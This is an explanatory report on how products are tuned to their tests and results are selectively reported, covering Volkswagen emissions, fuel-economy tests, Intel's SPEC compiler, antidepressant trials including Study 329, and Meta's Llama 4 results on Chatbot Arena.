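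The report called the cars A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions in grams per kilometre. The limit was 0.043.

| Where | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
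| Los Angeles, highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles, city | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego, city | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco, city | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

The Los Angeles city route gives the most informative comparison because it is nearly the same route from which the official test's speed schedule was developed. Car A emitted 23 times the limit there and 45 times what it had emitted in the laboratory, a difference that unusual driving can hardly explain. The difference might have been even larger under matching conditions, because the laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the road runs began with a warm engine.

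Car C stayed close to the limit everywhere except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times as much. A diesel could therefore pass the test and still be fairly clean in ordinary driving.

The laboratory results in the table come from the Air Resources Board's own certification laboratory, where both Volkswagens passed easily. They would have passed however often the board repeated the test. Independent testing does not help if it uses the same procedure that the product was built to recognise.

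Thompson and colleagues suggested innocent reasons for car B's emissions, such as an undersized catalyst or an attempt to save urea solution, without accusing anyone. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

### A year and a half of other explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions. According to facts the company later admitted, supervisors chose to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October employees gave the Air Resources Board false reasons for the discrepancy, including driving patterns and technical problems. The company also offered "fixes". In March 2015 the Board approved the 2016 models with larger engines after employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured it that those cars did not have the same problem, although they also contained a defeat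 device.

The regulators asked increasingly specific questions, ran more tests, and threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have concealed the defeat device at a meeting with the board the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA issued a public notice of violation on 18 September.

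That notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to DW's *Volkswagen accused of evading clean air standards*. The EPA issued another in November for cars with larger engines. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the US total at about 590,000 cars and says that those with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted level. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

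Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion bring the total to $20 billion. The company also had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment used to catch it.

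### The fuel figures that broke no law

A carmaker can also tailor a car to a test without using software that detects the test. For many years, the official fuel consumption figures shown to European buyers of new cars came from a laboratory test called the NEDC. The ICCT compared these figures with fuel consumption on the road. The gap was 8 per cent in 2001 and 38 per cent in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*. *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* reports a later record of 42 per cent.

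The rules gave carmakers a lot of leeway. According to the ICCT in 2015, a carmaker tested a "representative" car for carbon dioxide, and production cars could emit 8 per cent more. No authority repeated the test before approving the model. The test was also gentle. On a common measure of how hard a driver accelerates, the NEDC scored 0.15, while the city routes that Thompson and colleagues drove in California scored between 0.27 and 0.33. A carmaker could improve its official figure by making an engine use less fuel in slow, smooth driving, even if the engine used as much as before in traffic.

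Tuning accounts for only part of the gap. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the research, confirms that driving style, traffic and the way a car is equipped make a large difference. These factors explain why a gap exists better than why it grew fivefold. The gap was bound to grow somewhat as cars became more economical, because a fixed amount of extra fuel, such as air conditioning might use, is a larger share of a smaller official figure. But a one-third fall in official consumption would only widen a gap of 8 per cent to 12 per cent. Most of the remaining growth probably came from fitting cars to the test.

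### New tests in Europe

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, notes that regulators had specified the old test in precise detail so that results would be reproducible and comparable. That precision also made the test easy to detect. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added a Real Driving Emissions test, which takes place on ordinary roads.

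*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) shows that a small change to an emissions test can greatly change the result. Researchers drove a car through the NEDC and then through altered versions of it. In one version, the speed stayed within 14 km/h of the official schedule, but the car emitted 3.24 times as much nitrogen oxide. Another version, with deviations of up to 15 km/h, made only a small difference. An increase like the one in the first version doesn't prove that the software contains a defeat device, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

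The limit on road emissions applied to air pollutants but not to carbon dioxide, and the ICCT wanted it to apply to both. ICCT researcher Uwe Tietge, quoted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), said that the fuel gap had grown much less in the United States, where independent checks of cars on the road were long-standing practice. This is some evidence that such checks work, but American fuel ratings also draw on five driving schedules, including fast driving and cold weather, which may explain part of the difference.

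In 2017, Europe began replacing its laboratory test for fuel consumption, the NEDC, with a more realistic one, the WLTP. In a press release, the ICCT puts the 2018 gap between official and on-road consumption at 33 per cent under the old test and 8 per cent under the new one. The gap was smaller because the official figures were more realistic, not because cars used less fuel. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024) reports that the gap had grown back to 14 per cent by 2022. Official consumption had fallen by 7.3 per cent since 2018 but on-road consumption by only 2.3 per cent, so about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

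The new test therefore removed most of the gap at once, but within four years makers had apparently begun to tune their cars to it. The European Union has since required makers to report how much fuel new cars use on the road, as recorded by on-board meters. *On the Way to 'Real-World' CO2 Values?* (2026) is the ICCT's first analysis of these data, which cover about 8 million cars. Unless a maker tampers with the meter, it can improve this measurement only by making cars that use less fuel when their owners drive them.

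### Intel's compiler

SPEC publishes standard benchmarks for computers. Its CPU 2017 suite contains the source code of real programs, including xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. A server maker runs the code through a compiler, which translates it into instructions for the processor, and then times how fast the resulting program runs. The speed therefore depends on the compiler as well as the chip.

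In 2024 SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 published results for machines with Intel processors. The warning on one affected result page, SPEC (2023), says that the compiler improved performance on the xalancbmk benchmark specifically, "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", through a change with "narrow applicability". Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* identifies the compiler as Intel's own. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimisation, but it left the old ones in its database for reference.

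One program can affect the overall score a good deal. The score for this part of the suite is the geometric mean of ten programs' results, so a compiler that doubled the speed of one program and left the other nine unchanged would multiply the score by $2^{1/10}$, an increase of about 7 per cent. A buyer would naturally assume that the machine was 7 per cent faster at most things.

SPEC's rule is meant to encourage optimisations that help many programs. It is easy to apply at the extremes. A compiler that handles every loop more efficiently helps everyone, while one that looks for a benchmark's name and substitutes a prepared answer is cheating. Most real optimisations fall in between. Suppose a compiler rearranges data in memory in a way that helps one program in 500, and xalancbmk is one of them. Customers with similar programs also benefit, and SPEC has to decide how many such customers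 are enough.

SPEC also can't judge whether an optimization is legitimate by where the idea came from. Compiler engineers look for programs that run slowly, and benchmarks are an obvious place to start, so a general improvement may begin with studying SPEC's code. An optimization that relies on knowledge of the benchmark's dataset is more suspicious, because a compiler normally has to produce instructions that work well on whatever data the user supplies later.

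Changing the benchmark a little and timing it again would be more informative. If the gain disappears when someone reorders the code or supplies different documents, the optimisation was specific to the test. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* applied the same reasoning to driving schedules, and this reasoning also applies to AI models that developers have trained towards a coding benchmark.

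The computers ran xalancbmk as fast as reported, and in its warning SPEC does not accuse Intel or the server makers of reporting false times. Similarly, European cars used as little fuel in the laboratory as reported. Volkswagen's test results were also accurate measurements, but the company lied about how it had obtained them.

### Who could act on the evidence

The university's road tests were cheap. Slides by West Virginia University (2019) put the award at about $69,000 and say that "serendipity played a major role". They also credit the Air Resources Board with "carr[ying] the torch" afterwards. That seems fair, because the measurements showed that something was wrong, but Volkswagen could keep offering explanations as long as the regulators would listen. It confessed when they were about to stop it from selling its next models.

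The ICCT had no such power over fuel figures. For more than a decade it published the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption, based partly on records kept by drivers, and for most of that time the gap grew. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* reports that when the gap stabilised, the ICCT's Europe director, Peter Mock, asked the European Commission to find a way to penalise carmakers whose figures were unrealistically low.

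SPEC owned the benchmark and the database, so it could reject the optimisation without a court ruling or the consent of Intel's customers. It did so only after publishing more than 2,600 results.

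## Drug companies and the trials they did not publish

SPEC could put a warning on every affected result because it had all of them in one database. Doctors had no such database for drug trials. They learned whether a medicine worked mainly from journal articles, so they missed trials that nobody wrote up. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) explains his worst case, in which journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that find an effect by luck, and the rest stay in researchers' drawers.

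### Comparing the regulator's files with the journals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug, has a fuller record of trials than the journals do. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. When it applies, it must report the results from those methods and hand over the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyse.

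*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, to find out what the journals had left out. Erick Turner had been an FDA reviewer. Reviews of the four newest drugs were on the agency's website, but for the other eight the team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The team then looked for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

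For each trial, they compared the FDA's verdict on the main outcome, which the company had chosen in advance, with the result the article presented most prominently. They classed a trial as questionable if, for example, the drug failed on the main outcome but did well on several others.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
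|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94 per cent) reported positive results, whereas 51 per cent of the trials in the FDA's files were positive.

The articles also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured strength by the effect size

$$g = \frac{\text{average improvement on the drug} - \text{average improvement on placebo}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

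Across all the drugs, the effect size $g$ was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. On a depression scale where patients' improvement has a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs would beat placebo by 2.5 points in the FDA's data and by 3.3 in the journals. For individual drugs, the effect size in the journals was 11 to 69 per cent higher.

Missing trials account for only part of this inflation. For the published trials alone, the FDA's figures give a $g$ of 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from leaving out the unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 from how articles reported the published ones.

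Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, but the journal articles overstated how well the drugs worked. That matters to a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects. The data don't show whether companies didn't submit the bad results or editors rejected them. The team also excluded articles that covered several trials, so it probably counted a few trials as unpublished when their results had appeared in some form.

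A common check for unpublished trials is the funnel plot, which sets each trial's result against its size and looks lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows these plots for the published trials of 12 drugs. By eye, none looks suspicious, although 60 per cent of the trials of sertraline and 67 per cent of those of bupropion were unpublished. The unravelling argument requires readers to notice when results are withheld, and readers of the journals had no way to know that these trials existed.

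### What changed for newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, much as before, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47 per cent) appeared in articles that agreed with the FDA, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. Selective reporting inflated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the inflation disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

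Reporting varied widely between drugs. For the two newest, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, every trial was published in agreement with the FDA's verdict. For vilazodone, only the two positive trials were published, not the five negative ones, and the effect size in the journals was 0.28 instead of 0.16.

The makers of desvenlafaxine reported two failed trials in a subtler way, publishing them only as a combined analysis that departed from the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant and came first in both the abstract and the results section. The separate failures appeared on the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the difference from placebo was well within what chance could produce.

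### Study 329 and the switched outcomes

In 11 of the older antidepressant trials, the drug failed on its main outcome and the article led with a different, positive one. Nine of these articles omitted the original outcome. Researchers use the term "outcome switching" for changing which result counts as the main one after the fact.

The best-documented example is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored it. Patients took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol, the plan written before the trial began, named two main outcomes. One was the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score had at least halved or dropped to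 8 or less. The protocol also listed six secondary outcomes and set 4 points on the Hamilton scale as the smallest difference from placebo that would matter to patients.

In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors published the results in a leading journal of child psychiatry and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective at these ages. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the data as the protocol had specified. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. About 67 per cent of patients responded to paroxetine and 55 per cent to placebo. Chance could easily explain both differences, and none of the secondary outcomes showed a significant effect either.

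Keller's article had reported four significant results, and none of the four measures was in the protocol. The company's internal report on the trial had compared the drugs with placebo on 28 measures. If a drug does nothing, and each of 28 independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, then the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 0.76.$$

The measures in a depression trial overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5 per cent. Fixing the main outcome beforehand removes this freedom to choose.

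According to the internal report, the company had added the four measures in an "analysis plan" about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. That would be a milder fault than choosing the measures after seeing the results. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never got it. Their own figures for how well the drugs worked matched those in the internal report, so the disagreement is over which results should have been presented as the main finding.

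Keller's article and the reanalysis disagreed more sharply about harm. The article reported five cases of suicidal or self-injurious behaviour on paroxetine, while the reanalysis found 11, compared with one or two on placebo. The company had classified most such events as "emotional lability". The article also left out side effects that affected fewer than 5 per cent of patients, and it grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common on placebo too.

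Counting harms takes more judgement than averaging scores, and Le Noury and colleagues concede that others might classify some cases differently. GSK gave them access to about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only through a remote desktop so awkward that in practice one person had to do the reading, and they checked the records of 93 patients. They also had conflicts of interest, as one of them had testified for plaintiffs suing GSK over paroxetine and a law firm had paid another for expert analysis in a case over this trial. GSK has denied that the 2001 article is misleading, and The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015) reports that Keller stood by its conclusions.

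Long before the reanalysis, SmithKline Beecham sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine for uses that the FDA had not approved, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article.

Even then, the journal attached no warning to the article until September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. By that time, other papers had cited the article 451 times (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had no standing to bring it, and the journal's own review was still under way (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

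### Registering trials in advance

The main remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers state publicly, before running a study, what they will measure and how they will judge it. A 1997 law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Each entry must name the trial's main and secondary outcomes. Companies were slow to use it until 2004, when an international committee of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registration then rose by 73 per cent over five months in 2005. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and ordered a public database of their results.

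In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined whether the results of 55 large trials changed around the time registration began. The trials tested drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, and all were funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, 2 of 25 (8 per cent) did.

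Investigators had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the share before 2000.

That is good circumstantial evidence, but the comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall. Registration began for all the trials at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the figures equally well. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some of these explanations. For example, about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later drugs weren't being compared with stronger alternatives. They take more seriously the possibility that ordinary care for heart patients had improved,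 which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials.

The early and later trials also seem to have measured different things. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. Most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This difference can't explain the whole fall in the success rate, because among trials that counted such events, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards, by a rough sorting of the trials.

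Registration also only works on trials that somebody registers. The 2022 study of newer antidepressants lists 30 trials, 22 of them with a public registry number. Results from all 22 appeared in a journal. Results from six of the other eight did not, and all six were negative. Some of the eight may predate routine registration, so the pattern doesn't show that registering a trial gets it published. The two desvenlafaxine trials that appeared only in a misleadingly positive combined analysis were registered, which suggests that a registry does little about a misleading article unless someone compares the article with the registry entry.

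Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that companies and universities that broke the 2007 law had run up more than $5 billion in fines that the government had not collected. They add that many journals that claim to require advance registration still publish trials that registered late or not at all. They credit the new rules with much of the improvement since 2008, but say lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced a good deal of it anyway.

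### Who has the full set of results

Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had a list of them, made before anyone knew the results. The agency could require the list because no company can sell a new drug without its approval. But the FDA's files alone did not protect doctors. For years, the unfavourable results on the older antidepressants were in reviews that outsiders had to request on paper, while the journals made the drugs look better.

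A company can also be made to disclose its trial results. GSK has had to post all of its results online, so *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could analyse every paroxetine trial that GSK had sponsored, published or not.

To repeat Turner's study on AI models, an outsider would need a list of the evaluations that a developer planned for each model, with the harness, number of attempts and scoring rule fixed beforehand, and every score. It is unclear which body, if any, has these records. The developer is the obvious place to look, as GSK was for Study 329. An outside tester has only the results of its own tests, and a benchmark's owner has only the scores that developers choose to submit.

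Such a list would also be harder to compile than the FDA's. A drug trial takes months and needs hundreds of patients and a written protocol, so it is fairly clear when one has taken place. But a developer can run a benchmark dozens of times in a week while adjusting the settings, and someone would have to decide which runs were tests and which were preparation. Pre-registering AI evaluations would settle this in advance, if developers had as strong a reason to register as drug companies have to seek approval.

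## Meta's Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

The operators of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, run every test on their own website, so they see all the scores, including those of models that developers never release. In 2025 outside researchers reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models there shortly before it announced one high score.

The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It has since become a company, which changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena.

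### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types in a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Because visitors can ask whatever they like, a developer can't simply train a model to memorise the test. But there is no answer key, so a wrong answer that reads well can win.

Raw win rates would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, which people also use to rank athletes and video-game players. It gives each AI model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

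$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The published ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64 per cent of their battles, the Arena's term for these comparisons. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if the Arena has never compared A and C directly.

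### The version that scored 1417

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, cited a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" that was different from the one people could download.

By 8 April the Arena's operators had said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. They also released more than 2,000 of its battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, gives an example in which the model was asked what time it was and replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but didn't answer the question.

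The Arena then tested the downloadable version. It did worse than several older models from other companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News.

Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge (*Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*) that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on the Arena. The Verge added that the Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had correctly labelled the model as experimental but had not told readers that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model.

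The score of 1417 was an accurate measurement, as were the Volkswagens' laboratory results. Tuning a model to voters' taste is metric gaming if it wins votes without improving the answers. How far that happened here is debatable, but advertising one model with another model's score is harder to defend.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, saying that the "results were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

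If the team did this on several benchmarks, the launch results described a combination of models that nobody could use. But LeCun didn't identify the benchmarks in his quoted remarks, and Meta had disclosed one case, the experimental version on the Arena, in its launch announcement. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was also leaving to start his own company and criticising Meta's AI division more generally. Branford and Kraft (2026) call the episode "admitted manipulation" in *The Benchmark Trap*. That fairly describes what LeCun said, but in Gabriel's statement Meta had conceded only that it tested custom variants.

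### Twenty-seven private variants

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the Arena as a whole. It combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They say they became suspicious when one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than they expected. When they asked the operators about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once.

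The Arena's public data leaves out private tests, so the team collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model who had made it and accepted the answer if it was consistent. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rises to 43 with the Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. These counts are estimates because models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them. Meta's lead over other companies also partly reflects the timing, since Llama 4 came out just after this period.

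The abstract for the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta. It describes one provider that tested 27 private variants before making public a model that took second place.

Singh and colleagues say that developers could "retract" scores. The Arena's operators described the same practice differently in their first response, which Willison quotes. They said they published a score only for the model a developer released, which prevented developers from reporting only their highest score. But a developer saw the private scores before deciding what to release, so it could release the highest scorer and the other scores would stay private. The safeguard failed altogether in Maverick's case, because the leaderboard showed a score for a version Meta had not released.

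### How much picking the best score adds

Suppose a developer submits $N$ variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of $R$. Each measured score is $R$ plus a random error, which is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (the standard error). The highest of the $N$ errors is below $z\sigma$ only if all of them are, and the chance of that is $\Phi(z)^N$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance for a single error. Averaging over this distribution gives

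$$E[\text{highest score}] = R + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, d\!\left[\Phi(z)^N\right].$$

The multiplier $c_N$ is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score among them will therefore be about two standard errors too high on average.

The size of a standard error depends on the number of votes. If a model wins about half of its $n$ battles, its win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. When two models are evenly matched, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.00144, so

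$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.5}{0.00144\,\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}.$$

After 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. After 3,000 votes it would score about 13 points too high. A 22-point advantage means winning 53 per cent of battles instead of 50. Few users would notice that difference, but it can affect a model's rank when many models have similar scores.

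In March 2025, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to Chatbot Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points each, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is unsurprising, since two identical models with standard errors of 11 points would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who saw both scores before releasing the model could have chosen the higher one and listed the model four places higher.

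Variants usually differ in their true ratings. Suppose that the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each score has a standard error of 11. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 11^2} \approx 23$, and the highest will be about 46 points above the average. As with regressional Goodhart, only part of that lead is real, here $20^2/(20^2 + 11^2)$, or 77 per cent. With a fresh set of voters, the winner's lead would shrink to about 35 points.

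The 35 points come from ordinary product development. A company that builds 27 candidates and releases the one people like best helps its customers, provided that voters and customers like the same things. Cohere's researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. A developer would be foolish to ignore that difference, even though some of it is probably luck.

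The version of Maverick that Meta offered for download was different from the one that had scored 1417, so people who downloaded it didn't benefit from the selection.

The missing scores matter even when a developer releases its top-scoring variant, because, Willison argues, they would help people judge how good the company is at building useful models. The leaderboard would show the same rating for a company whose 27 variants all score around 1400 and a company with one variant at 1400 and 26 far below. The first company knows how to make a good chatbot, while the second may have been lucky.

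### Who sees the questions

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model sees every question the Arena sends to that model, so a developer testing more variants sees more questions. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers of unreleased models could also receive up to 20 per cent of the votes.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 per cent. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for one from Reka, a small startup. The operators replied that they show the best models more often to give users a better experience.

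The data is useful partly because visitors repeat questions. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January. To find out how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material, with Arena conversations making up 0, 30 and 70 per cent of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B.

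| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. The MMLU result is weak evidence for this, because training on conversations might make a model more useful without helping it on multiple-choice questions.

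The Arena's operators objected that the experiment provides no evidence about Arena ratings, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6 per cent with the Arena's human rankings. But by Goodhart's law, that correlation may not hold once someone trains a model on this kind of data. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps a model give answers to Arena-style questions that an AI judge prefers. It is still unknown how many rating points this would add with human voters.

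The study also criticises how the operators retired models. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models had only 47. This can distort the ratings because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same, and the mix of questions had changed. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. In a simulation with four imaginary models, removing one halfway through, as the questions changed, produced a different final ranking. Singh and colleagues had given those models extreme strengths and weaknesses, so the simulation does not show how much retirement changed the real ranking.

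### What voters reward

Voters' preference for a certain style was no secret when Meta tuned Maverick. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the Arena, had published rankings that corrected for an answer's length and its number of headers, bold passages and list items. The correction adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma \cdot (s_i - s_j).$$

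Here $\beta_i$ is the logarithm of model $i$'s strength, $s_i$ lists the style features of its answer, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly each feature affects votes. If voters tend to choose longer answers whichever model wrote them, $\gamma$ accounts for this preference, and long-winded models lose their advantage.

The correction can be too large, because a longer answer sometimes wins by explaining more. It also adjusts only for the style features it measures, which in 2024 did not include emoticons or a friendly tone. The effect of style on votes varies with the task. After finding a different effect in votes on models that search the web, the operators stopped applying the correction to that ranking by default in August 2025.

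Surge AI goes much further and claims that voters prefer what looks impressive to what is correct. Its staff examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. That figure is questionable because, if each vote were a simple choice between two answers, coin tosses would disagree with the staff about half the time, and random votes would not produce stable differences between models. Surge AI also sells expert human judgement, so it benefits if people distrust public votes.

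### The Arena's reply

The operators disputed several other claims in the study, mainly an estimate that private testing could add 100 points to a rating. They said the study had obtained this figure by drawing random numbers with an arbitrary spread, and that the choice of spread determined the result. In their own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, and somewhat less if some votes are ties, because counting a tie as half a win reduces the noise. The operators' figure is therefore credible for identical variants. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that the study's simulation mixed this noise with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

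Singh and colleagues' paper now describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. The reported gain is about 50 points for 20 variants in the text, but about 100 points for 10 in a summary box. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than twice the noise after 1,000 votes. So unless the simulated models had very few votes, most of the 50 points must come from real differences between them.

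The operators also said that the bias from picking the best score soon disappears because new votes keep arriving. Votes cast after the developer chooses are free of this bias, but if the old votes still count, the new ones only dilute it. With 3,000 votes from before the choice and 3,000 from after, half the bias would remain.

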